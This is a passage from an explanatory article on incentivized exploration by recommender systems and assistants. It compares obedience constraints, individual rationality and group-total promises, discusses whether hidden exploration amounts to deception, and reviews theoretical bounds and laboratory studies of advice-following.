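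| Obedience constraint | The user's knowledge | Everything the system may have seen | Yes | Up to half the time, for the second user | No |
| Group total, 5% allowance | The options' true values | All users so far | From the 20th user | From the 20th user | From the 20th user |

A system that keeps the strictest promise to individuals can still break the promise to the group. If A is worth 2, a strict fiduciary recommends B to the second user. If B then turns out to be worth 0, the first two users have received 2 in total, which is less than 3.8, or 95% of what A would have given them. The group total is calculated from the options' true values, so it doesn't help that B was the best bet.

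### Two ways to add up the same gains

Bahar and colleagues (2025) call individual rationality and the obedience constraint "orthogonal" because individual rationality depends on what the system knows and obedience depends on what the user knows. A small grid shows the difference. Each row stands for something the system might have seen, and each column for an option it might recommend. Each cell holds the chance of that combination multiplied by the user's expected gain over taking A.

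Here is the grid for the second user under the obedient policy described earlier, which always recommends B when A is worth 2 and recommends it half the time when A is worth 8.

| A is worth | User hears "A" | User hears "B" | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | +1 | +1 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Column total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The user knows the column but not the row, so the obedience constraint requires every column total to be at least zero. When there are more options, the same comparison applies to each of the others. The system knows the row, so lottery-level IR requires every row total to be at least zero. Option-level IR requires every cell to be at least zero.

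It follows that obedience protects users by their own lights, however many options there are. Write R for the recommended option and D for the default. Taking the obedience constraint for each option X with D as the alternative, multiplying it by the chance of hearing X and adding up the results gives

E[value of R] − E[value of D] = Σ Pr[R = X] × E[value of X − value of D | R = X] ≥ 0

In the grid, this means that if no column total is negative, the grand total can't be negative either. A user who intends to follow the recommendation therefore expects, before hearing it, to do at least as well as by acting alone. The same argument works for rows, so lottery-level IR also implies this.

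But neither promise implies the other. In the grid above, both column totals are zero, so the policy is obedient, yet the row for A = 8 is negative. Given what the system knows in that row, it recommends B half the time at an expected loss of 4, which breaks both versions of IR.

Now suppose the system recommends A when A is worth 8. When A is worth 2, it recommends B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3.

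| A is worth | User hears "A" | User hears "B" | User hears "C" | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Column total | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

This policy satisfies lottery-level IR because the rows balance, but it is not obedient because the column for C is negative. No choice of odds can make it obedient, since A is always worth at least C's mean.

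A system can keep both promises and still give someone advice that, given the system's information, has a lower expected reward than acting alone. Similarly, every row and column of a grid can have a total of at least zero while one cell is negative. Only option-level IR rules out such advice. In the modified example where A is sometimes worth 0, the algorithm that Bahar and colleagues designed to keep both promises will recommend C to some users when A is worth 2.

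### What the user happens to know

The less users know, the less the obedience constraint protects them. If a user learns that A is worth 8, the column total no longer matters to them, and they will refuse B. If users knew everything the system knows, only the greedy policy would be obedient.

Chakarov and colleagues study cases in between, such as drivers who may have heard a traffic report on the radio. In one of their examples, each user has a 50% chance of seeing all the earlier results. If the system can identify who has seen them, it can recommend the best-looking option to those people and explore on the others. Everyone still has reason to follow the advice, but all of the exploration falls on the people who know least, and the constraint doesn't account for whether this is fair. IR would give both kinds of user the same protection, because it depends only on the information the system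 has.

If the system can't tell which users have seen the results, its advice has to suit both those who have and those who haven't. It can then never recommend B once A has turned out well, and regret grows in proportion to the number of users. (Chakarov and colleagues show that in this example the system can still get users to explore by sending messages other than recommendations.) The system's freedom to explore therefore depends on whether it alone has the data, or at least knows who else does.

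### Why none of the promises covers the result

A user's reward depends on something nobody knows yet. When A is worth 2, even a strict fiduciary recommends B, and in 60% of cases the user then gets 2 less than they would have alone.

A system that promised never to let this happen could recommend an untried option only if its lowest possible value was at least A's value. B and C can both be worth 0, so nobody would ever try them. If rewards are noisy, even recommending a well-tested option would sometimes break the promise, and so would recommending the default if its rewards varied.

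An operator could still compensate users for bad results. The variant of conservative exploration that applies to received rewards also comes closer to protecting users from bad results, but it covers only their total reward, not each individual's. Without such measures, an honest assistant has to say that its promise is about expected results, and whose expectations it is based on.

### Is hidden exploration deception?

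Deceiving people usually means making them believe something false. Hidden exploration doesn't do this in the standard model, where users know the rule, work out the odds and accept them. A user who hears "B" from the obedient policy above thinks there is a one in three chance that A is worth 8, and A is worth 8 in exactly a third of such cases.

This defence depends on the commitment and trust that the standard model assumes. Mansour and colleagues add that users must either trust that following the advice is their best choice or be able to check this, if necessary through a third party. A driver who falsely believes that a navigation app always recommends the fastest known route doesn't meet these conditions, and the app's exploration works partly because of that belief.

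Publishing the rule may not be enough. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) requires that anyone who pays attention could, in principle, unmask each instance of influence. If a government announced that it would put subliminal images into television programmes to encourage healthy eating, citizens would know what type of influence to expect but could not recognise any single instance. A school cafeteria that puts the carrots at the front also influences people, but a watchful customer can see what it has done. Bovens thinks this difference explains why people accept the cafeteria and object to the images. A later review, *Transparency and Nudging*, likewise distinguishes disclosing in public records that nudges are in use from making them transparent to people at the moment of choice.

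Hidden exploration cannot meet Bovens's requirement, because the user would refuse an exploratory "B" if they could tell it from any other "B". It is still better in one respect than both of Bovens's examples, which work by getting around people's reasoning. An obedient recommendation works even on someone who reasons perfectly and knows the rule, because it exploits only the user's ignorance of earlier results.

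An operator could partly meet the requirement by telling explorers afterwards. In the standard model, disclosure would do no harm once every option worth testing has been tried and everyone is getting the best one, because past users have already chosen and new ones would not want to choose differently.

A public rule also doesn't guarantee that users benefit much. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) models a platform that has its own interest in which product people buy. The platform gains from making its recommendation algorithm public, but consumers may lose. In one case, people who search for products have the same expected payoff as they would if the recommendations contained no information. The second user in the example likewise gains nothing on average at the highest permitted rate of exploration, even though the system in that example has no interests of its own.

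### If the user finds out later

We can test both the defence of hidden exploration and the charge of manipulation that Bahar and colleagues make by supposing that the second user later learns everything the system knew. The system knew that A was worth 8 but recommended B, and the user accepted. The operator could answer that the user had agreed to the odds. The user could reply that they agreed only because they didn't know what the system knew.

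Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, give a reason to take the user's side. They imagine a stranger, Teresa, who can treat two children, Adam and Bill, who are about to go blind. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, rated 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The other would give Adam full sight and leave Bill severely impaired, at 0.65. Teresa knows which child would gain full sight, but Bill's guardian thinks each is equally likely to. The guardian therefore expects 0.825 for Bill from the second medicine and favours it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that Teresa can't justify that choice to Bill by pointing to the guardian's approval, since she knows it rests on ignorance. She couldn't do so either if she shared the guardian's ignorance but could have learned the truth without effort or expense. An operator therefore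 can't escape the objection by choosing not to look at its own data.

The operator has a better answer if the agreement came before anyone knew A's value. The second user would then have faced a real gamble, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their argument doesn't touch gambles in which only one person's interests are at stake and nobody knows the result. But users of a real assistant arrive after the data, and nobody asked them beforehand. The second user would also have had no reason to agree, because they would have gained nothing on average. The defence is stronger for later users. A third user would have had a reason to agree, because under the best obedient policy that user expects 0.8 more than from acting alone.

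People may object to being test subjects even if the odds are fair. Slivkins notes that the standard model omits, among other things, an aversion to being singled out for exploration. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) provides some related evidence about sellers. People who learned afterwards that an AI had been trying to persuade them reacted against it, and those whom the researchers had explicitly warned about sponsored products reacted just as strongly as the rest. People may be more forgiving of an assistant that explores to benefit other users, since its motive is better than a seller's, but the result makes it doubtful that a notice in the terms of service would be enough to prevent objections.

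### Does the lottery escape the complaint?

A user who draws C under lottery-level IR can make a similar complaint after learning that A was worth 2. Bahar and colleagues stress that users see the option drawn, not the lottery. The system already has the result of the draw when it shows the user that option.

The defence, as before, is that the promise applies before the draw. At that point, a user who knew everything the system knew would have had no reason to prefer acting alone to the lottery. The same defence can't justify the obedient system to the user who got B when A was worth 8.

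Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe two views of why equal chances are fair, and these views differ on how much the lost chance of getting B should console the user who drew C. On the first view, a lottery is fair only because it prevents favouritism, so the user's only consolation is the assurance that nobody picked on them. On the second, a chance is itself a share of something valuable, and having had it makes a bad result less unfair. The second view supports the lottery more strongly, provided that the system kept to the odds.

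On either view, the user can still complain that recommending B outright would have been better for them. Anyone who had seen the data would have taken B, so the lottery also depends on keeping the data from users, unless the system chooses for them. Option-level IR is open to the same complaint to some extent, since it also lets the system pass over the option that looks best. A strict fiduciary is the only adviser in these examples that could show each user its full record at the time and still expect them to take the advice.

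## How much learning each promise gives up

A strict fiduciary can show users its full record, but it may never try options that would have served later users better. Some of the other promises only delay learning, while others permanently prevent some of it.

The next table shows both effects for options A, B and C. It gives the average reward of users who arrive after the system has finished exploring, assuming that users take whatever the system recommends under IR.

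| Promise | A is worth 8 | A is worth 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 8 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Strict fiduciary or option-level IR | 8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Lottery-level IR | 8 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Obedience constraint | 8.8 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Group total, 5% allowance | 9.07 | 5.77 | 7.42 |
| Full exploration, no promise | 9.07 | 5.77 | 7.42 |

If C did not exist, an obedient system would still reach 7.0, which would then be the highest possible average, and both versions of IR would stay at 6.6. Under IR, the system can never test B when A is worth 8, so each later user gets 0.4 less on average. Over a million users, the total loss is about 400,000, compared with 5.2 under the best obedient policy.

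With C available, neither promise allows everything. No obedient system can get anyone to try C, so lottery-level IR does better than obedience when A is worth 2. An obedient system can't test an option if users can be sure that the default is better on average. Option-level IR rules out the test once the system's data show that the default is better, even if users can't be sure of it. Lottery-level IR still allows the test if the system can pair the option with a good enough one in a lottery.

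### Paying for obedience once

Hidden exploration slows a system down for as long as it learns. *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) shows that a system can limit this slowdown to an initial phase, in which it collects some results for every option before switching to Thompson sampling.

In each round, Thompson sampling draws a possible value for every option from the current probability distribution over their values, then recommends the option with the highest draw. The probability that it recommends an option therefore equals the probability that the option is the best, given the results so far.

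With too little data, users would not follow Thompson sampling's recommendations. After the first user has taken A, there is a 40% chance that B is better, whether A is worth 8 or 2, because B is better only if it is worth 10. Thompson sampling therefore recommends B to the second user 40% of the time in both cases. This user learns nothing about A from the recommendation, so they still expect 5 from A and 4 from B, and they refuse.

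Once the system has seen both values, it recommends only the better option, and users have every reason to follow. With noisy rewards it approaches this point gradually. Sellke and Slivkins prove that, if the options' values are independent, Thompson sampling is obedient once every option has at least

constant × log(1/δ) / ε²

results. Here δ is the smallest probability that any option has of being the best. To find ε, take each pair of options, average the amount by which one exceeds the other, counting negative amounts as zero, and pick the smallest of these averages. In the example with A and B, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.4, so the formula gives about 23 times the constant.

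The proof compares the system with one that is given every value and so recommends B only when B is best. Users told "B" by that system would gain by a clear margin, measured by ε. The real system's errors shrink with the square root of the number of results and eventually become smaller than this margin. After that, more data never reduces the benefit of following the advice. The real system has to fix the date of the switch in advance, because otherwise users could infer from the timing how the early tests had gone.

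If all options have the same prior mean, Thompson sampling is obedient from the first user. Otherwise, the loss from requiring obedience is the time it takes to collect the first results.

### How exploration can grow

Sellke and Slivkins designed an algorithm to collect those results, in which exploration grows exponentially. It works in phases of a fixed number of users and tests the options one at a time, starting with the highest prior mean.

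Suppose it is B's turn, and let p be the probability that the system has tested B by now. At first p may be tiny, because the system can hide a test only among rare cases, such as those where every earlier option has produced nothing but failures. In each later phase, the system does one of three things:

1. If it has already tested B, it uses the results to recommend B when they look good.
2. If it has not, it tests B with a small probability.
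3. Otherwise, it recommends the option that looks best.

Users who hear "B" can't tell which of these happened. The first case has probability p and gives them an average gain of λ, so it adds pλ to their expected gain. A test can lower a user's outcome by at most 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the system can run new tests with a total probability of pλ without leaving these users worse off on average. The probability that it has tested B then rises from p to p(1 + λ), which allows more tests in the next phase.

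In the example, if both values were known, switching from A to B whenever B was better would gain 0.2 on average. The proof guarantees a tenth of this, so λ is 0.02 and p grows by 2% per phase. If p starts at one in a million, B is certain to have been tested after about 700 phases. At a constant rate of one test per million users, the first test would take a million users on average.

### Strong beliefs

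The number of phases depends mainly on λ, which is small if B rarely beats the default. Strong beliefs make λ small because they make surprises unlikely.

A lower bound that applies to every obedient system makes this precise. Whenever users hear "B", B must be at least as good as A on average. This must also hold when we add up all T users. If B is worse than A, at least one user has to take the loss for the system to find out. If B is better, at most T users can gain. The gains can therefore cover the losses only if

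T ≥ E[amount by which A exceeds B] / E[amount by which B exceeds A]

where both averages again count negative amounts as zero.

Suppose users expect 5 from A and 4 from B, with normally distributed uncertainty about each. The next table shows the bound for beliefs of different strengths. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as much evidence.

| Standard deviation of each belief | Relative amount of evidence | Fewest users needed to be sure of testing B |
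|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 16 | about 4,100 |
| 0.125 | 64 | about 4.4 billion |

Sellke and Slivkins prove that this pattern is general. The number of users needed grows exponentially with the strength of beliefs when those beliefs follow either a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1 or a beta distribution.

In the last row, if the beliefs are right, B is so unlikely to be better that never testing it lowers each user's expected payoff by less than a billionth of a unit. Even a system free to order a test of B would need just as many users before the expected gains covered the expected loss. Never testing B does real harm when users are overconfident, because B may then have a good chance of being better even though they don't believe it. This case can't arise in the model, where the system and its users share the same correct prior.

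Strong beliefs are less of a problem when they concern only one option, and people often know their default well and the alternatives poorly. For two options with beta distributions, Sellke and Slivkins show that the number of users needed grows exponentially with the strength of belief about the unfamiliar option, but only with the square of the strength of belief about the familiar one. This doesn't help when users have firm beliefs about two or more options.

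### Many options

The number of options usually matters less than the strength of beliefs. With many options, the initial chance of hiding a test can be exponentially small, because all the earlier options have to perform poorly at once. But this chance grows exponentially, so starting with one a thousand times smaller adds only a fixed number of phases. Sellke and Slivkins prove that the number of users needed typically grows at most with the cube of the number of options, and that a refined version of the algorithm makes it proportional to the number of options.

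As an exception, the number of users needed to test an option can grow exponentially with the number of options. Suppose one option can never be worth more than 0.5, while all the others have a mean of 0.6. A user told to take the weak option could instead pick one of the others at random. The more of them there are, the more certain their average is to be close to 0.6, so cases where the weak option is better than a random pick become exponentially rare.

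The best order of tests also differs between the promises. Cohen and Mansour (2019), in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, found the best obedient policy for any number of options in the simple case where values are fixed and every option except the default is either good or bad. This policy finishes testing the more promising options before it starts on the less promising ones, and no obedient policy finishes exploring sooner. Under lottery-level IR, that order would use up the promising options, which the system needs in order to balance its lotteries.

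### Options that share features

In the cases so far, testing one option has given no information about the others. In practice, options often share features. Someone who enjoys one spicy dish will probably enjoy another, so a system may not have to test every dish.

Schiffer and Sellke study options whose reward is a weighted sum of their features, with unknown weights. The number of users needed to collect the first data can grow exponentially with the number of features. They prove that it grows only polynomially if the options form a ball, meaning that every combination of features up to a certain overall size is available.

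The shape of the set of options matters because, on a ball, even a weak signal slightly shifts which option is best. Suppose there are two features, and the system has learned the weight of the first but not of the second. It recommends an option that includes a little of the second feature, then subtracts the known part of the rewards to get a weak signal about the unknown weight. With that signal, it can recommend an option with twice as much of the second feature. This gives a stronger signal, and the amount doubles again. Starting from a millionth, the amount reaches about one after 20 doublings.

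If the set of options has corners and the option that looks best at first is at one of them, a weak signal may not change the best choice. Users then keep taking the same option, and the signal never gets stronger. Schiffer and Sellke expect their method to work for other smooth shapes, but they have proved it only for the ball.

After this phase, the system can again switch to Thompson sampling. For a broad class of priors, following its recommendations is then at least approximately the user's best choice, and total regret is a fixed amount plus a term that grows with the square root of the number of users.

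The result is more useful for an assistant that can adjust its recommendations gradually, for example by changing the mix of investments in a portfolio, than for one that must choose from a list of separate items.

### The worst case for individual rationality

For IR, the main cost is what the system never learns. Bahar and colleagues measure this by dividing the average reward without the promise by the average reward with it, for a very large number of users who follow every recommendation. With K options and rewards from 0 to H, they construct a case in which lottery-level IR reduces the average by a factor of at least

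H × (1 − e^(−K/H))

For ten options and rewards up to 10, this is about 6.3.

In this case, the default is always worth 1. Each of the other nine options is worth 10 with a probability just under 1/10 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is just under 1. Any lottery that includes one of them has a lower mean than the default, so under the promise the system has to recommend the default forever. Without the promise, the system could try all nine. It would find a 10 with a probability of about 0.61, and later users would get 6.5 on average.

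The factor is so large because IR gives no weight to gains for other people. An expected loss of 0.001 for one user blocks a gain of 5.5 for every later user. Still, the case doesn't support obedience, because users know that the default is always worth 1 and would refuse the other options. A promise that covered only the group's total and allowed a 5% loss would let the system try one option for every 20 users and get through all nine by the 180th. Paying users a very small amount to try the other options would also work.

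Two similar cases compare the stricter promises. Both replace one of the nine risky options with a safe one and make the default uncertain.

In the first example, the safe option is always worth 2, and the default is worth 10 with a probability of about 1/9 and otherwise 1. If the default is worth 1, option-level IR allows the safe option but not the risky ones, while a lottery can mix the safe option with risky ones. In the second example, the safe option is always worth 1, and the default is worth 0 or 2 with about equal probability. If the default is worth 0, a strict fiduciary recommends the safe option forever, while option-level IR allows the risky ones.

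| Comparison | Average under the stricter rule | Average under the looser rule | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery-level IR and no promise | 1.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Option-level IR and lottery-level IR | 2.9 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| Strict fiduciary and option-level IR | 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

Each row describes a different problem, so we can't multiply the factors to get the total cost of the strictest promise.

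IR can also give up little learning. Bahar and colleagues consider options whose values are all equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to H, with a default that is very slightly better on average. About half the time, the default is worth less than H/2, so every other option has a higher mean and the system may try them all. The rest of the time, the system can use only the default, which is then worth 3H/4 on average. The loss factor is at most 8/7 however many options there are, and about 1.10 with ten. Option-level IR does equally well here because the system never needs a lottery.

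How much learning individual rationality (IR) gives up depends on how often the default option turns out badly. The loss is greatest when the default is reliable and the alternatives are unlikely to do better.

### Time to compute the plan

Lottery-level IR also requires planning, because the order of trials matters. The planning step of FEE, the algorithm that Bahar and colleagues designed for this promise, takes on the order of 2^K × K² × H² steps. It must cover every possible set of untried options, and each additional option doubles the number of sets. With rewards up to 10, ten options take about 10 million steps and thirty take about 100 trillion.

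The simpler rule in the 2025 paper by Bahar and colleagues takes on the order of K log K steps for K options, as sorting a list of them would. For thirty options, that is about 150 steps. The rule is optimal in the long run if the options that look worse than the default are stochastically ordered, as described earlier. Without that condition, large problems may still take too much computation to solve, although the system can do the planning before the first user arrives.

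A system that plans faster may still need just as many users. If the best option found so far beats the default by only 0.1, and an untried option has a mean 1 below the default, a fair lottery between them picks the untried option with probability 1/11. It takes 11 users on average to get one result from that option.

### A service with many users and many possible answers

For a service with many users, a one-off loss matters less than a permanent one. If exploration takes 10,000 users, they make up 1% of the first million and 0.001% of the first billion, but a loss of 0.4 per user stays the same however many users there are. The operator of a large service who wants it to learn therefore has reason to prefer a promise of obedience or a promise about the group total to IR, unless users' defaults often turn out badly.

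Having many possible answers is a harder problem. If every option has to be tested separately, the system needs at least one user per option, whichever promise applies. An assistant that writes text or code can produce more answers than it will ever have users, so results that treat each option separately are not useful for comparing its individual answers. An operator could group the answers into a few types, such as short and long explanations, and treat each type as an option. The system would then learn which type works better on average, but not which answer is best. Using features that answers share is more promising, if a weighted sum of those features predicts how good an answer is.

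Even where the theorems apply, they rarely give an operator a usable number. Sellke and Slivkins's upper bound includes the cube of their lower bound, so if the lower bound is 1,000 users, the upper bound can be more than a billion. These bounds show that strong beliefs sharply increase the number of users needed, but not whether a million users are enough. Schiffer and Sellke's bound grows with at least the ninth power of the number of features, so for ten features it is at least a billion times a constant that they do not specify. The results on IR are similarly imprecise, since with ten options the loss factor could be close to 1 or above 6.

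To use any of these bounds, an operator must also know the prior, including how strongly users believe in their defaults. Ramalingam and colleagues drop this requirement for the obedience promise, but users may still do slightly better by ignoring the advice.

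## Whether real users follow advice as the models assume

An obedient system learns only if users respond to its recommendations as the theory predicts. The standard model, as Slivkins sets it out, relies on five assumptions about them:

1. They share one prior with the system.
2. They know the policy by which the system picks its recommendations, and their own place in line.
3. They work out the probabilities exactly and choose the option with the highest expected reward, however small the difference. They also assume that earlier users did the same.
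4. They know nothing about earlier results beyond what the recommendation tells them.
5. They trust the system to keep to its policy.

In the example with A and B, if the system recommends B half the time when A is worth 8, the second user should respond to hearing "B" by lowering their estimate of A from 5 to 4, which makes the two options equally good. A user who revises the estimate only half as far still expects 4.5 from A and refuses B. The system could persuade this user by recommending B only one time in five when A is worth 8. A user who never revises the estimate refuses B however rarely the system explores. A user who simply trusts the system accepts B even if the system always recommends it, and so gets 4 on average, 1 less than they would get alone.

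### Users who may have seen the results

Chakarov and colleagues drop the fourth assumption. In their example from earlier, each user has a 50% chance of privately seeing all past results. Once A has turned out to be worth 8, an obedient system can't explore, because it can't identify the users who would refuse B. Their default option can take any value from 0 to 1, but the argument also works when A is worth either 8 or 2.

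The system can solve this problem by no longer requiring that every user follow its advice. When A is worth 8, it sends the message "B" to the second user just under half the time, as it would if nobody had outside information. A user who has seen the 8 ignores the message and takes A, while a user who hasn't seen it reasons as before and takes B. So the second user tries B in about a quarter of the cases where A is worth 8.

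The third user is easier to persuade. If the system now sends "B" whenever A is worth 8 and B is still untried, an uninformed third user who follows the message loses 1.5 on average from those cases but gains 1.7 on average from the cases where someone has already found that B is worth 10. Uninformed users therefore follow. They make up half of all users, so each message has an even chance of leading to the user trying B, and the system soon learns what B is worth.

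This doesn't contradict the revelation principle, because a system can replace a message with a recommendation only if it can predict what the message would lead the user to choose. Here the same message leads one user to A and another to B, and the system can't distinguish between them.

Hidden exploration can still work when most users have seen the results, but it takes longer. If only one user in a hundred has not seen them, a trial takes a little over a hundred users on average. If everyone sees the full history, no message can help, and users together follow the greedy policy.

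### Users who ignore small differences

People often don't bother to switch for a small gain. A driver may stay on a recommended route even though another would save a minute. Chakarov and colleagues show that this reluctance to switch can be enough to stop the learning, even when users have no outside information.

In their example, with one choice of numbers and rewards multiplied by ten, a risky option is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, so its mean is 5. A safer option is worth 5.25 or 4.5 with equal probability, so its mean is 4.875. If users respond to any difference in means, however small, the first user takes the risky option and the system tells the second user the result. If it was 10, the safer option can't be better. If it was 0, the second user tries the safer option. Either way, the system then knows which option is best.

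Now suppose users switch only for an expected gain of more than 1. The first user may take the safer option, because its expected value is only 0.125 lower. Whatever that option turns out to be worth, the risky option's mean of 5 is at most 0.5 higher, so the next user won't switch either. The system has no results for the risky option, so it can't give users a reason to switch. Every user may keep taking the safer option, even though there is an even chance that the risky one is worth 10. The average loss is about 2.6 per user.

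This is a worst case because it requires all users to err in the same direction. If a single user took the risky option out of curiosity or by mistake, the system would learn its value at once. Random errors therefore help the system explore, and the harm comes from shared habits, such as staying with what is familiar.

### Users who disagree about the options

The first assumption, that users share a prior, is hard to defend for a service with millions of users. Chakarov and colleagues also consider users who can't settle on one prior. In another of their examples, with the payoffs again multiplied by ten, users know that one of two options is worth 5 and the other 0, but have no view on which is which. A third option is worth 5.5 or 2.5 with equal probability.

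If users accept any advice that isn't clearly inferior, the system first recommends the third option. If that turns out to be worth 2.5, the system recommends one of the other two, and the result reveals the value of both. But if users choose for themselves among all the options they consider reasonable, they may stay with the 2.5 for fear of getting 0. The system can't tell them which of the other two options is the good one until someone tries one, so it may never learn.

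Ramalingam and colleagues let users have different priors, none of which the system knows. They judge the system by its *swap regret*. To calculate this, we take all the rounds in which the system recommended some option X and find the most those users could have gained in total by all taking one other option instead. We then add up these gains for every X.

The obedience constraint and swap regret both concern whether users who hear "X" would do better with another option. The only difference is that the constraint applies to a single user, while swap regret covers all the places in the queue. This difference disappears for users who have no idea of their own place, because what they expect is an average over all the places. If swap regret is low, they have little to gain by ignoring the advice. Some algorithms keep swap regret low for every possible sequence of rewards, so this holds whatever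 the users believe about the rewards.

For example, with a thousand users, the policy of full exploration recommends A to the first, B to the second and the better option to the other 998. Its total swap regret is at most 8, or 0.008 per user, whatever A and B are worth.

A user who knows they are second would refuse B under this policy. But consider a user who has no idea of their place, and who thinks that B is worth 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If B is worth 10, then 999 users hear "B" and gain 5 each on average by following. If B is worth 0, only one user hears "B", and that user loses 5 on average. Following "B" is therefore the best choice if

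999 × p > 1 − p

which means that p is more than 1 in 1,000. By a similar calculation, following "A" is the best choice if p is less than 999 in 1,000. Users whose estimates lie anywhere between these extremes can all follow the same policy, and the system doesn't need to ask for their estimates.

With noisy rewards, swap regret doesn't stop growing, so the general theorem is only approximate. If swap regret averages r per user, and a user expects to hear "X" with probability h, then ignoring "X" can gain that user at most

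r / h

on average. For example, if r is 0.05 and h is 0.4, the most a user can gain is 0.125. If h is only 0.01, the limit is 5, which is no protection at all. Ramalingam and colleagues therefore assume that every user gives each option some minimum chance of being the best by a clear margin. A system with low regret must then recommend each option reasonably often, at least as far as the user can tell, which keeps h from being too small.

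The theorem still holds if users know roughly where they are in the queue, but they must be unsure over a range somewhat longer than the square root of the number of users, which is about a thousand places for a million users. Ramalingam and colleagues say that for someone who would otherwise be certain of being customer number 113,495, an uncertainty of about 500 places either way is roughly enough. The theorem also holds if users believe that the options' values change over time, as long as they change slowly.

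### What "nearly" leaves open

The theorem limits how much a user can lose by following the advice, but it doesn't show that the user would lose anything by refusing it. A user who hears "B" may find two options almost equally good and choose either. In the example with the risky and the safer option, this kind of freedom was enough to stop the assistant from learning.

Each user's reason to follow the advice also depends on whether other users follow it. The regret guarantee holds only if people take the system's recommendations, so users who think earlier users ignored the advice can't rely on the guarantee. Everyone following the advice is an approximate equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria in which few people follow it.

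A more practical problem is that the first users of a new service often know they are early. Most exploration happens at the start, so the theorem depends most on these users being unsure how early they are, yet they may be the least unsure. A navigation app could avoid this problem in a city where it already has many users, since a driver can't tell how many others have tried a newly opened road. A company launching its first product would find it harder to avoid.

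Unlike disagreements about quality, differences in taste can't be resolved with more data. A few meals can show which of two users is right about how good a restaurant's kitchen is, but they won't reconcile the users if only one likes spicy food. Immorlica and colleagues studied this case in *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (2019), aiming to learn the best recommendation for each kind of user. A guarantee that averages over all users would not be enough, because people who know their own tastes will judge the advice by how well it suits people like them.

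### Whether the system keeps to its policy

The fifth assumption can fail even when the system is designed only to benefit its users as a group. Suppose it has announced that it will recommend B half the time when A is worth 8. Once it learns that A is worth 8, recommending B every time serves that goal better, since the expected gain to a thousand later users is far greater than the loss to one. A second user who foresees this will learn nothing about A from a recommendation of B, so they will expect 5 from A and refuse. The user will refuse even if they only suspect that the true rate is 60% rather than 50%, because A is then worth 4.25 on average when the system recommends B.

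The system therefore benefits from committing to a policy it can't change later. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) gives a condition under which an adviser that can't commit to a policy does as well as one that can. The adviser runs experiments in private, then chooses which results to show and explains how it got them. The user knows that the adviser may be hiding other results. This finding is of little help to a system that explores in secret, because the adviser in the model persuades by showing evidence. The only evidence the system could show the second user is A's result, and if that result were an 8, the user would refuse B.

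Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested in the laboratory how commitment affects communication. People broadly reacted to commitment in the direction the theory predicts, but some senders seemed not to notice its effects. They revealed too much when receivers could verify the information and too little when receivers could not. If people overlook commitment even in a simple game, an operator can't assume that a published policy will have its full effect on users.

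### What people did in the laboratory

*Persuading an audience* (Ziegler, 2023) is the most direct test of the obedience constraint. Two participants each decided whether to invest, without knowing whether conditions were good or bad. Investing paid only in good conditions. A computer that knew the conditions always recommended investing when they were good, and sometimes when they were bad. The participants knew how often it recommended investing in bad conditions, so they were in much the same position as the second user who hears "B".

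Ziegler varied how often the computer gave bad advice. Participants earned 170 points if they didn't invest. At the lowest rate of bad advice, those who followed the recommendations could expect to earn at least 22 points more than that. At the middle rate, the expected gain was under 5 points, so the recommendations only just satisfied the obedience constraint. At the highest rate, participants who followed could expect to lose more than 5 points relative to not investing.

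Participants followed 78% to 90% of recommendations when the theory predicted they would follow all of them, and still followed 66% when it predicted they would not follow all. The constraint therefore predicts the direction of people's behaviour quite well, and Ziegler found that participants revised their beliefs almost as much as they should. But the number of people who follow advice falls gradually as the advice gets worse, whereas the theory predicts that everyone will refuse as soon as following it no longer benefits them.

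Ziegler also found that people invested less after the computer gave bad advice to them but not to the other member of their pair. They did not react this way when both had received the same bad advice. Ziegler suggests that people dislike being treated differently. This is a problem for a system that explores in secret, because it gives the worse recommendation to one user and not to the next. Users who find out may react more strongly than the size of their loss would suggest.

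In a second experiment, people replaced the computer as advisers and earned more when the participants they advised invested. Participants followed their recommendations slightly less often than the computer's. The typical adviser chose the highest rate of bad advice that still satisfied the constraint, and those who erred tended to give too much of it.

*An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (Zhu and Savla, 2022) studies route choice, which is closer to the problem of a navigation app. In the experiment, 33 students each made 100 choices among three routes. Before each choice, they saw an obedient recommendation, a forecast of travel times and a rating of the advice by earlier participants. By the end, the students followed the recommendations very often and the rating was close to its maximum.

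This evidence is weaker than it appears. Zhu and Savla told the students to follow the advice in proportion to the displayed rating, and paid them a bonus for choosing as earlier participants had, not for arriving quickly. The students also saw the actual travel time on every route after each choice, so they could check whether the advice had been good. Drivers normally see only the time on the route they took.

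Users distrust advice more readily when they doubt the adviser's motives. In *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, Ballyk (2025) had 135 participants play 20 rounds of a game in which a receiver guesses which of three pots contains a seed. The seed is most likely to be in the first pot and least likely to be in the third. A third of the time, the receiver's recommendation comes from an informed person with the same interests, and otherwise it comes from a computer that always recommends the third pot.

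In an average round, 70% of receivers accepted advice to choose the second pot and refused advice to choose the third. They were right to do so. Even if every informed adviser told the truth, accepting advice to choose the third pot would pay $12.59 on average, compared with $13.41 for staying with the first. But as a result, an honest adviser who knew the seed was in the third pot could not get most receivers to choose it. The best this adviser could do was recommend the second pot, which paid more than the first. Only 21% of advisers did this in the first round and 45% in the last.

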